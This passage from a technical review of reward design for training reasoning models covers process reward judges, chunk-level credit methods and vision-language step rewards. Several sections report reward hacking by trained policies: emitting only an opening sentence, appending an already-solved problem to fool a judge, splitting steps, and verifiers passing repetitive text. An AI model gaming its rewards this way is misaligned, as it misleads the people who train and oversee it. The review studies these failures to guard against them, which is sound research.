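| Failed five-step solution | 2.75 | −1.4 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus 20 junk steps at 0.13 | 5.35 | −14.8 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus 20 restatements at 0.85 | 19.75 | −1.4 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Correct five-step solution | 4.25 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One restatement and nothing else | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

Only summing the step scores rewards padding. But under Clip and the minimum, a response that restates the question and stops gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, without risking an error. Delta gives a single restatement no reward, but a second restatement would raise the reward to 0.85. Clip, the minimum and Delta all need an answer reward to make solving the problem worthwhile.

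In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by GRPO on AIME problems, with the lowest step score from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter judge as the only reward. Within 100 training steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy's whole response was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The same judge and lowest-score rule had resisted a different attack, in which the researchers inserted up to 100 optimised tokens into flawed solutions. Resistance to tampering with an existing solution is evidently a poor guide to what happens when the policy can choose not to write one.

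They also trained against a smaller judge from Skywork, which estimates the chance of success, and used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. To find out what the policy had learned, they had another model reword its responses without changing the mathematics. On new problems, rewording lowered the average reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so 43 per cent of the gain came from style. AIME problems are far too hard for a model of this size to earn much reward by solving them, so these runs probably exaggerate how quickly a stronger policy would start to hack the reward. Rewarding the wording of reasoning may also teach a policy to write what looks sound to a judge, which would make its reasoning a less reliable guide for the people who oversee it.

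The minimum also gives no step credit for anything after the worst step, including a correction. If the policy miscounts the divisors in step 4, notices the mistake and reaches 12, the response gets the same low value as one that never recovered. *Stop Summation* argues that later steps don't contribute to the objective. This is true when the objective is the minimum, but those steps can still help solve the problem.

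The rule also relies on a single score, which may be wrong. If a judge wrongly gives a very low score to 2 per cent of valid steps, independently, a correct solution has a 10 per cent chance of containing such a score if it has five steps, 40 per cent if it has 25 and 87 per cent if it has 100. An average would dilute one bad score, but the smooth minimum at $T=0.1$ hardly does, and in the nine-step example it gives the worst score 82 per cent of the weight. The rule therefore seems best suited to fairly short solutions and to judges that rarely give valid steps very low scores.

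*VeriGate* limits the judge's influence by using step scores only when the answer check gives GRPO no signal, such as when every response in a group fails. In its comparison, training on the judge's score alone raised that score rapidly, but the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. When step scores were restricted this way, both rose together.

### False passes and sudden collapse

An answer check doesn't always protect a run from reward hacking. *Stop Summation* describes a Qwen2.5-7B run that combined answer checks with step scores at double weight. Up to step 360, some wrong responses were long and repetitive, but none of the responses marked correct were. At step 361, the verifier began to pass long, highly repetitive responses. By step 365, accuracy and reward had collapsed.

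The researchers attribute the collapse to these false passes. A verifier that checks only the final answer ignores endless repetition, so GRPO-style training reinforces every repeated token. The step judge's training data contained no such text, and the judge did not catch it either. The timing fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out that something else in the run caused both the repetition and the collapse. Automatically detecting repetitive responses and giving them a reward of 0 helped little, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the measure missed.

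Trained answer verifiers fail in cruder ways. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the training reward with GPT-4o's judgments on 1,000 questions at each checkpoint. One fine-tuned verifier accepted responses consisting of a single opening brace or long meaningless text. A rule-based verifier remained stable in the same test.

### Stronger judges

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, offer the best case for using a stronger judge. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to check every step in writing before judging the solution. To produce the training labels, another model checked each solution 16 times and a majority vote settled the label for each step, so no reference answers were needed. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO, using only the judge's final verdict as the reward. It averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9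 per cent when trained on exact answer checks.

Training with a judge that gave step verdicts without explaining them reached only 44.1 per cent, although that judge scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5 compared with 65.7). A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will work in training.

Even the stronger judge was easy to exploit until the researchers added restrictions:

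- The policy appended an unrelated problem it had already solved. The judge checked that one and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell nearly to zero. The remedy was a format rule allowing one answer and no text after it.
- When 40 per cent of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many pieces to raise that share.
- When the reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step.

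The best use of the step verdicts was to cancel credit with the wrong sign. A correct step in a failed response got an advantage of zero instead of a penalty, and a wrong step in a successful response got zero instead of a reward. In the divisor problem, the insight in step 2 would therefore not be penalized. This method averaged 44.0 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1 for the final verdict alone, but it needed a penalty on the number of steps to keep the model from splitting them.

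### Judges that change with the policy

Retraining the judge as the policy trains keeps the policy from optimizing against a fixed target. Cui tracked how well PRIME's judge could tell right responses from wrong ones during training. A frozen judge started with high accuracy but gradually became less accurate, while judges that learned from each new batch improved. A judge trained on 500,000 extra examples also did worse than one that started as a copy of the policy, perhaps because the copy learned only from the policy's own text. The test measured accuracy on whole responses, so it doesn't show that the individual step scores stayed accurate.

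Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, ran the same comparison with a judge that scores whole answers. After each batch, they take a response that a strict rule has marked correct, have a language model corrupt it until the answer is wrong, and train the judge to score the original higher. The rule suits this purpose because it rarely passes a wrong answer, though it rejects many right ones.

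| Reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 |
| Rule-based answer check | 57.6 |
| Frozen judge | 29.7 |
| Continually updated judge | 58.1 |

The run with the frozen judge collapsed around step 120, as its reward jumped to nearly 1. Updating the judge prevented this, and the judge's accuracy on a separate test stayed close to 90 per cent. The updated judge beat the rule-based check by only half a point, so there is little reason to replace a good rule where one exists.

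Similar hacking occurs in agents, which act over many turns. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step reward kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The method trains a new judge on each new policy's attempts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a second model to expose the judge's errors before a policy exploits them. This model receives +1 for a wrong step that the judge accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the judge catches and −1 for a correct step, while the judge is rewarded for classifying steps correctly.

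Correcting a flawed evaluator may not undo what the policy has already learned. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model that had begun to exploit such an evaluator. The researchers made copies of the model and continued training them under six different rewards. When they closed one loophole, the model moved to another that was still rewarded. An accurate reward suppressed the exploit, but the exploit came back quickly once the researchers restored the flawed reward.

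Most of these experiments trained policies of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so there is little evidence from larger models. Cui also ran PRIME on a 32-billion-parameter model, which improved more than the 7-billion-parameter one but stopped improving after about 50 steps, possibly because its responses had become too similar. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it developed R1. Continual updating has better support than judge size alone, but none of these studies tested either in a long run on a frontier-sized model.

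### Auditing a judge before training

Arunkumar and colleagues tested reward hacking on a task with an exact process reward. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and a 4-billion-parameter model explains the decision by citing the features responsible. Because the program's rules are fully known, a computer can list every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision and score the explanation exactly.

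Training on this exact score raised it from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 over two runs. The researchers then rewarded explanations for citing enough features to guarantee the decision, without penalizing irrelevant ones. The measured reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. By the end of training, the model had learned to cite about eight of the ten features. Its explanations did not grow unusually long, so a length limit would not have detected the problem.

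They could largely predict this before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker preferred the worse of two, and whether its scores tended to be too high or too low. The exploited checker preferred the worse explanation 21 per cent of the time, and its scores were too high. Together with a short trial run, this audit predicted the kind of failure, but the size of the damage varied between setups. One language-model judge passed the audit and did no harm in training. Most reasoning tasks have no exact score to audit against. The closest substitute is a set of steps labelled by people, preferably including the padded and near-empty responses that a policy is likely to produce.

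## Chunk-level credit: where to cut the reasoning and how to value each piece

Sampling continuations estimates a step's value without a trained judge that the policy could exploit, but it takes a lot of computation and the estimates are noisy. Chunk-level methods reduce both problems by valuing fewer points in each response. They need a rule for cutting the reasoning into chunks and a way to value each chunk.

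### Fewer estimates, each more accurate

In the failed divisor solution, steps 1 and 2 together raise the chance of success by 0.40, and steps 3 to 5 lower it by 0.80. Valuing every step takes five estimates, one at the start and one after each of the first four steps, because the actual reward supplies the value at the end. Valuing these two chunks takes only two estimates, at the start and after step 2. With a budget of 45 continuations, each estimate gets nine for steps and 22 or 23 for chunks. The next table shows the resulting credits, with the standard deviation due to sampling after each ± sign.

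| Step | True advantage | Credit by step | Credit by chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 0 | 0 ± 0.23 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| 2. Finds the key idea | +0.40 | +0.40 ± 0.21 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| 3. Factorises 60 | 0 | 0 ± 0.19 | −0.80 ± 0.08 |
| 4. Miscounts the divisors | −0.70 | −0.70 ± 0.17 | −0.80 ± 0.08 |
| 5. Gives 6 as the answer | −0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.10 | −0.80 ± 0.08 |

The noise in the first gain falls from 0.21 to 0.13, but steps 3 and 5 now share the blame for step 4, and the restatement shares the credit for the idea.

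Sharing credit within a chunk doesn't bias the update, as long as each cut depends only on text already written. A step's chunk credit is its own advantage plus the changes in value from the earlier and later steps in the chunk. The earlier changes don't depend on the step, so they act as part of a baseline. The later changes average to zero over the policy's possible continuations.

But they add noise. Four in five continuations from step 3 succeed, giving it a chunk credit of about +0.20, and the rest give it about −0.80. With sampling error included, the standard deviation is 0.41, compared with 0.19 for step-level credit, so the chunk is worse for this step.

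Merging steps therefore reduces the sampling error but adds noise from neighbouring steps. It is worthwhile when the merged steps barely change the chance of success, as seems true of most steps, or when valuing every step would take too much computation. *ViRC* (2025), a vision-language method, rewards units of several steps partly to avoid the noise of step-level rewards.

### Where to cut

Ideally, the cuts would fall just before and just after the steps that change the outcome. Finding those steps exactly would require estimating step-level values, which chunking is meant to avoid, so practical rules rely on signals that take less compute.

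| Rule | Where the cuts fall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | After a set number of tokens | Can split a single calculation |
| Line breaks and cue words | At new lines or words such as "wait" and "therefore" | Spends samples on routine lines |
| Uncertain tokens | Where the policy was unsure what to write next | The uncertainty may concern only the wording |
| Provisional answers | Where the response commits to an answer | Gives no information before the first answer |

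Few experiments compare these rules directly. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), fixed-length chunks gave 58.7 per cent accuracy on AIME24. Cutting at line breaks and cue words, with limits on chunk length, gave 61.3 per cent in the same 19 hours of training. Having a language model choose the cuts gave 61.6 per cent but took 35 hours. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 2.6-point gap between the first two rules amounts to less than one problem. The best-supported finding is that using a language model to choose the cuts added 16 hours of training and improved accuracy little.

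Cue words also tie a method to one language. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) uses them by default because they take little compute, but offers the alternative of cutting where token probabilities reach a local low, on the reasoning that more continuations are plausible at the start of a new thought. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) combines cue words with token uncertainty. It takes the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, keeps those that mark a logical transition, such as "thus" or "however", and moves each cut to a sentence boundary.

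Uncertainty can be concentrated in a few tokens. *GEAR* (2026), a method for agents, cuts where the entropy of a single token crosses a threshold. Averaging the entropy over eight tokens worked less well, apparently because it smoothed the peaks and detected boundaries late.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (*RREDCoT*, 2026) point out that a policy's uncertainty may reflect only a choice between synonyms. They start with a cut at every line break, then repeatedly merge the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until a set number remains. This keeps the cuts at natural breaks and uses fewer of them where the text is predictable. However, the method needs the finished response, so later text can affect where an earlier cut falls, and the guarantee of an unbiased update no longer strictly applies.

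A critic can also use chunks. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) computes PPO's advantages only at chunk boundaries, which leaves out the critic's noisy predictions in between. If $\lambda=0.95$ applies once per chunk, a change in the critic's prediction ten chunks ahead keeps a weight of 0.60, whereas applying it at every token leaves a weight of about 0.006 after 100 tokens. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) defines values for whole reasoning steps, with boundaries at high-entropy tokens.

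### Segment Policy Optimization

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of chunk size, cutting rule and token selection separately in *Segment Policy Optimization*. Their method, SPO, has one version for short reasoning and another for long reasoning. The version for short reasoning, SPO-chain, marks every token that the policy generated with a probability below 0.9 as a cutpoint, and ends a chunk after every five cutpoints.

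The aim is to give each chunk the same number of places where the solution could have gone differently. For a fixed number of chunks $K$, this minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}|\mathcal U\cap \text{chunk}_k|^2,$$

where $\mathcal U$ is the set of cutpoints. In one example from GSM8K, someone is selling 600 pine trees and 24 maples, and the policy multiplies the price of a maple by 600. The digit 6 is a cutpoint, so the policy might well have written the correct number instead. The next line multiplies the price of a pine by 24 and contains no cutpoint at all. It is also wrong, but by then the policy was almost certain to write it. VinePPO, which cuts at line breaks, would spend samples on both ends of that line to measure a change close to zero.

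SPO-chain then values each chunk as VinePPO values a step, using nine continuations per boundary. The other new element is a mask, which gives the chunk's advantage only to its cutpoints:

$$\frac1Z\sum_k\sum_{t\in\text{chunk}_k}M_t\,\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_k\big)$$

$M_t$ is 1 for a cutpoint and 0 for any other token, and $Z$ is the number of cutpoints. The full objective also has a small penalty for drifting from the reference model. The argument for the mask is that a token the policy was nearly certain to write can't have changed the value much.

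Guo and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K with and without each element. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | All tokens | Cutpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| One advantage per response (GRPO) | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| One advantage per chunk (SPO-chain) | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The full method beats GRPO by 11.0 points, but adding the mask alone to GRPO gains 7.9 points and needs no extra sampling. Chunking adds 9.3 points without the mask and 3.1 with it, so their benefits evidently overlap, perhaps because both direct the update towards the tokens that matter. Comparing SPO with plain GRPO therefore overstates what chunk-level credit adds to a system that already uses the mask.

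The reason the mask helps GRPO so much is not obvious, but Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask reduces overfitting. In their GRPO run, training accuracy kept rising while the number of distinct responses fell and validation accuracy stalled early.

The mask also changes GRPO's average update. Suppose the policy reaches a point in the divisor problem where the chance of success is 0.80, and it chooses between two equivalent wordings with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Measured against the starting value of 0.40, both wordings get an average advantage of +0.40. Their updates would normally cancel out on average, but the mask lets only the rare wording get an update, so that wording becomes more likely. At a point where the chance of success has fallen below 0.40, the rare wording becomes less likely. The mask might therefore help preserve variety in promising solutions, but that is a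 conjecture. Chunk-level credit reduces the effect because it compares each token with a more recent value.

### How fine the chunks need to be

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of cutpoints per chunk while still valuing the chunks by sampling. Two cutpoints per chunk did slightly better than five, and 100 did much worse.

The responses in this test were short. In a separate comparison of cutting rules, dividing each response into three equal-length chunks used more samples than SPO-chain with an interval of five, so SPO-chain must have averaged fewer than three chunks per response, or roughly 15 cutpoints at most. An interval of 100 would nearly always put the whole response in one chunk, which amounts to answer-only credit with a sampled baseline. The result is good evidence that dividing a response into two or three parts helps and that dividing it further adds little on problems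 of this kind. Longer responses may need more chunks.

SPO-chain's cutting rule beat equal-length chunks and line breaks, despite using the fewest samples. SPO-chain was also more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, it only matched VinePPO's accuracy, though with far fewer chunks. Accuracy in that run kept rising after the researchers reduced the interval from ten to five. They take this as a sign that finer credit helped, but the policy was also getting more training.

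Assigning credit to smaller units does not in itself improve results. *ProCredit* (2026) tests this on agents by assigning the same progress reward at different granularities. Crediting each turn as a whole beat spreading the turn's reward evenly along its tokens, by 8.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. The token-level version gave later tokens in a turn less of the reward but added no information about which tokens had helped.

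### A tree of samples for long reasoning

SPO-chain discards its continuations after using them to estimate values. Suppose a 2,000-token response has cuts at 600 and 1,200 tokens. Sampling nine continuations from each cut would generate about 19,800 tokens, nearly ten times the 2,000 that the policy trains on.

The long version, SPO-tree, trains on the samples too. The policy writes six openings of a fixed length, continues each in six ways for the same length, and then finishes each of the resulting 36 texts in six ways. This produces 216 complete responses. A program checks their answers and works backwards, setting the value of each piece to the average value of the pieces that continue it:

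$$\hat V(n)=\frac{1}{|\mathrm{Ch}(n)|}\sum_{n'\in \mathrm{Ch}(n)}\hat V(n'),$$

where $\mathrm{Ch}(n)$ is the set of continuations of piece $n$. The advantage of a piece is its value minus the average for the six pieces that share its starting point. That average estimates the value at the starting point, so the advantage is again the value after the chunk minus the value before it.

With the same lengths as above, the tree takes 198,000 tokens, whereas 216 separate responses would take 432,000. Any of the 258 pieces with a nonzero advantage can serve as a training example. Since so many responses to one problem could unbalance an update, SPO-tree spreads them over eight rounds of training.

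Guo and colleagues also tried trees with four and eight branches at each point. For the same training time, the number of branches made little difference. Smaller trees did better early, because they covered more problems, and larger ones did better later. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gave slightly worse results than not dividing them.

*CATPO* (2026) notes that a tree whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal, like a uniform group in GRPO. Credit can also be coarse in long responses. In the MATH experiments, the cuts came after 600 and 1,200 tokens, so the last 2,800 tokens of a 4,000-token response formed a single chunk whose value was one final reward.

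For those experiments, Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. The next table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500 under different token limits at test time. DeepScaleR is a version of the same model that another group trained with GRPO on more data, with limits of up to 24,000 tokens.

| Limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree | DeepScaleR |
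|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 | 53.8 |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 | 74.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 87.8 |

SPO-tree beats GRPO by 11.6 points at the tightest token limit and by 7.6 at the next, but by only 0.8, or four problems out of 500, when the limit is long enough for the model to finish. On AIME24 with the longest limit, both scored 33.3 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from reaching answers in fewer tokens rather than from solving problems that GRPO's model could not.

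Even the gain in brevity may not come mainly from chunking, because SPO-tree used the mask and the GRPO baseline did not. On GSM8K, the mask alone added 7.9 points. A comparison with GRPO using the mask on MATH is missing.

Chunk values can also replace the verifier that Setlur and colleagues trained to predict a prover's progress. Guo and colleagues point out that if the prover is the policy itself, given several attempts, its chance of success can be calculated from the sampled value of a single attempt.

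### Credit at changes of answer

Some responses themselves show where they went wrong. A model may reach the right answer, keep checking, and finish with a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this answer drift. Its method, DASH, cuts a response at each point where it states an answer, for instance by writing "the answer is" or putting a result in a box, and compares each provisional answer with the reference.

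A chunk that ends in a right answer gets positive credit and one that ends in a wrong answer gets negative credit, whatever the final result. Tokens before the first provisional answer follow separate rules:

- If the final answer is right, they get the usual GRPO advantage.
- If the response found the right answer and lost it, they get a small positive credit.
- If the response never found the right answer, they get no credit or blame.

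Suppose a solution to the divisor problem reaches 12, but a later check omits the factor 5 and the final answer is 6. GRPO would give every token −0.82. DASH instead gives +0.08 to the reasoning that led to 12, and gives the tokens after it a penalty that grows from −0.82 to −2.46 the longer the solution continues in the wrong direction. It also gives less and less credit to repeated confirmations of a right answer, since full credit for each would encourage needless checking.

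The method helps little if no right answer appears along the way. In the original failed solution, the only answer is the 6 at the end, so the method assigns no credit or blame to the idea in step 2 or the slip in step 4.

DASH also changes the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. A response that drifts gets partial credit, which shrinks as the share of text after the drift grows. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

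| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.65 |
| GRPO | 56.95 |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.48 |
| GRPO with DASH, without the partial reward | 54.55 |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.13 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.45 |

Without the partial reward, chunk-level credit left the model worse than plain GRPO did and worse than it was before training, so the gain depends on this adjustment to the score of the whole response. The gains for the Nemotron model are also small, at 0.5 points over GRPO and 1.3 over Dr. GRPO, and on AIME 2025 Dr. GRPO did better without DASH. Adding DASH to GRPO helped two other models more, by 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 4.1 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

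The change in behaviour is clearer. Compared with Dr. GRPO, adding DASH made the Nemotron model abandon an approach 41 per cent less often, while response length stayed almost the same. However, the partial reward could create a new loophole, because a response that names several candidate answers, including the right one, would count as having found and lost it, and would score higher than an ordinary failure.

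### Chunks and response length

Other methods use chunks to decide which parts of a long response to shorten. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the reasoning at roughly equal lengths, moves each cut to the next line break, and measures how much each chunk raises the log-probability of the known answer. Most chunks raised it little or not at all, and only 4 per cent raised it by more than 0.5.

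The SWAP method penalizes a response that is longer than the median correct response to the same problem. It divides the penalty among the chunks, giving most of it to those with the smallest gains, and uses the chunk scores only when the response's answer is correct. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average response shrank from 9,775 to 3,486 tokens, and accuracy rose from 47.7 to 53.4 per cent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP scored 66.8 per cent with 4,072 tokens, about a tenth fewer than Laser-D, which adjusts the reward for the length of the whole response and scored 66.7 per cent with 4,573 tokens.

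*SHAPE* (2026) builds the length penalty into each chunk's advantage. If $\Phi$ is the estimated promise of the solution at a boundary, and $\gamma_k$ is a factor that falls from 1 as chunk $k$ gets longer, the chunk earns approximately

$$\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)-(1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_k).$$

With $\gamma_k=0.95$, a chunk that leaves the promise unchanged receives a penalty of 0.04 when the promise is 0.80, but only 0.005 when it is 0.10. The model is therefore penalized most for lingering over a solution that is nearly certain to succeed, and can explore with little penalty while it is still stuck.

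### Dividing the reward by Shapley values

All the methods so far value a chunk by what it adds to the text before it. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, instead average each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. In SPO's GSM8K results, for example, chunking adds 9.3 points if it comes first and 3.1 if it comes after the mask, so its Shapley value is 6.2. The mask adds 7.9 points if it comes first and 1.7 if it comes after chunking, so its value is 4.8. The two values add up to the full gain of 11.0 points.

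Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, apply this to models trained on human preferences, where a reward model scores the whole response. They divide the response into $N$ units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. To score a subset $S$ of the units, they blank out all the others and run the reward model on what remains. If that score is $v(S)$, the credit for unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

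The exact calculation needs a score for all $2^N$ subsets, which is about a million for 20 units. SCAR arranges the units in a hierarchy and mostly adds or removes whole groups, so the number of scores grows only with the square of $N$. Each unit receives its credit when the policy finishes generating it, and PPO uses these credits to update the policy.

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with giving the usual single reward at the end and with spreading that reward evenly over the tokens. The table shows average test rewards over five runs.

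| Task and model | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These scores come from reward models, so they could partly reflect reward hacking. Language-model judges also preferred SCAR's outputs to those of ordinary training, in 61.2 per cent of comparisons for summaries and 56.3 per cent for instructions, but that is a smaller advantage than the rewards might suggest. On summaries, crediting individual tokens produced less reward per hour of computation than a low-compute method based on the reward model's attention weights, while crediting phrases produced more than all the alternatives.

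The shares always add up to the original reward, and Cao and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same. But Shapley credit can break the assumption behind the reward-to-go rule, that a token can't affect earlier rewards. Suppose a policy earns 1 for stating a fact and then repeats it. Blanking out either statement leaves the score at 1, so each gets a credit of 0.5. The repetition added nothing, but it reduces the first statement's credit from 1 to 0.5 and earns a later reward of 0.5 that the policy would not have received by stopping. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) proposes a counterfactual version, in which each action earns its average share given the state, and also proves that the best policy is unchanged.

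SCAR is hard to apply to mathematics. Cao and colleagues note that it needs a reward model that can score partial text, and a rule that checks only the final answer can't do that. If a program blanks out everything in a correct divisor solution except "the answer is 12", the verifier still gives it a reward of 1, so the last line would get all the credit and the reasoning none.

### Redistributing the reward with a reference solution

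Ielanskyi and colleagues designed RREDCoT for problems with checkable answers. It builds on RUDDER, a 2019 method that trained a separate network to predict the final reward and credited each action with the change in that prediction. RREDCoT uses the language model itself as the predictor and requires a worked solution to each problem as well as the answer.

At each chunk boundary, it calculates the probability of the known answer $y^*$ and the probability of the reference solution $u^*$, given the problem $x$ and the reasoning so far. Chunk $k$'s share of the reward is proportional to the change in their sum:

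$$\sigma_k\propto\big[p(y^*\mid x,u_{\le k})-p(y^*\mid x,u_{<k})\big]+\big[p(u^*\mid x,u_{\le k})-p(u^*\mid x,u_{<k})\big]$$

The answer term is the same kind of signal that Wang and colleagues use in GRPO-VPS. It gives little credit to an idea that doesn't yet produce a number, which the solution term is meant to correct. If the reference solution to the divisor problem also counts the divisors of 60, then step 2 makes the rest of that solution more likely and earns credit before the reasoning is close to an answer.

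Another reference solution might factorise 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5 and count the permitted exponents, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. Step 2 could then make the reference less likely and lose credit, even though it is just as good. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge the estimates could be meaningless when a problem has several very different solutions, but they expect this to be rare in mathematics.

The method then multiplies the response's advantage by each chunk's share. Failed responses have a negative advantage, so the formula as written penalizes chunks with positive shares, which made the right solution more likely, and rewards chunks with negative shares, which made it less likely. The shares must also add up to 1 to preserve the total reward. In the main experiment, the researchers instead scaled them so that their absolute values add up to 1, which makes the shares themselves add up to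 less than 1 if any are negative.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | AIME26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 |

RREDCoT also scored about two points higher than GRPO on MATH500 and Minerva, but it scored lower on AIME25. It used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO, so a fair test would give GRPO the same amount. The researchers also used a different learning rate for each method because GRPO did worse with RREDCoT's.

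Sampling would have taken far more computation. Valuing up to 40 boundaries per response by sampling took 100 GPU-hours for just the 30 problems of AIME25. RREDCoT's credits correlated fairly well with sampled ones, especially late in a response. Measures of how much a chunk influenced the text after it, calculated without using the correct answer, differed from these credits and mostly tracked the size of the gradient.

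The sampling experiment also showed that cutting continuations off at a fixed length lost many that would have reached the right answer. Methods that do this to save computation therefore estimate values that are too low, particularly at points far from the end of the solution.

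## Vision-language reasoning: perception errors, step rewards and chunk rewards

A vision-language model can get a question wrong by misreading the image or by reasoning badly from a correct reading, and checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in March and 50 in April, and the model has to calculate the percentage increase, which is 25%. The table gives four invented responses and their GRPO advantages under an answer-only reward.

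| Response | March and April as read | Calculation | Answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 and 50 | 10/40 | 25% | +1 |
| B | 40 and 60 | 20/40 | 50% | −1 |
| C | 40 and 50 | 10/50 | 20% | −1 |
| D | 48 and 60 | 12/48 | 25% | +1 |

Response B calculates correctly from a misread bar. Response C reads both bars correctly but divides by the wrong one. GRPO penalizes every token in both responses. Response D misreads the axis scale, which makes both its figures a fifth too high. The error cancels in the division, so the answer is correct and GRPO reinforces the misreading. As *DyCo-RL* (2026) points out, a token that reads a value from the image gets the same learning signal as a token that draws a conclusion from earlier text.

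Sampling continuations after each step would locate the errors in B and C, because the chance of success falls at the misreading in B and at the division in C. It would not flag an error in D. The methods below use other sources of feedback, and several score the reading of the image separately from the reasoning.

### Step rewards from matching rules

*R1-VL* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewards intermediate steps without a trained judge. For each training problem, GPT-4 extracts key steps, such as an essential value or equation, from a reference solution, and each key step gets several equivalent wordings. A program then finds the share $k$ of key steps that appear in the response. A right answer earns $1+0.1k$, a wrong answer earns $0.1k$, and a response with no answer earns 0. A second rule adds 1 if the response describes the image and the approach, then works through the steps,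 then answers.

Despite its name, StepGRPO sums both rewards into one number per response and normalises that number within the group, as GRPO does. Every token in the response therefore still gets the same advantage.

The key steps also have little influence when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose the key steps of the chart problem are the two readings and the calculation 10/40, and all four responses have the required structure. Response A matches all three key steps and earns 2.10, B matches one and earns 1.03, C matches two and earns 1.07, and D matches none and earns 2.00. Their advantages are +1.10, −1.03, −0.96 and +0.90, so D does almost as well as A without matching any key steps.

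Matching key steps matters much more when every answer in a group is wrong. If four wrong responses match none, one, one and two of the three key steps, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. An answer-only reward would give all four an advantage of zero, and so no training signal. Zhang and colleagues wanted to solve this problem because small vision-language models often fail every attempt at a hard question. But step matching also gives the best of the four wrong responses a strong positive advantage on all its tokens, including its mistake.

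Following the required structure adds as much to the reward as answering correctly. A right answer without the structure can receive as little as 1, and a wrong answer with it receives at least that much. Fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning presumably makes most responses follow the structure, so this conflict may be rare.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 53.3 before training, 51.4 after GRPO and 57.1 after the full method. The GRPO model had skipped the fine-tuning stage, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step rewards. Zhang and colleagues also compared the rewards from the same fine-tuned starting point on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. The model scored 61.7 before reinforcement learning, 62.3 with answer rewards and 63.5 with step rewards. Step rewards therefore added 1.2 points over answer rewards,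 but this gain is uncertain because another of the paper's comparisons lists the fine-tuned model at 61.2 instead of 61.7.

### Step rewards from a large judge

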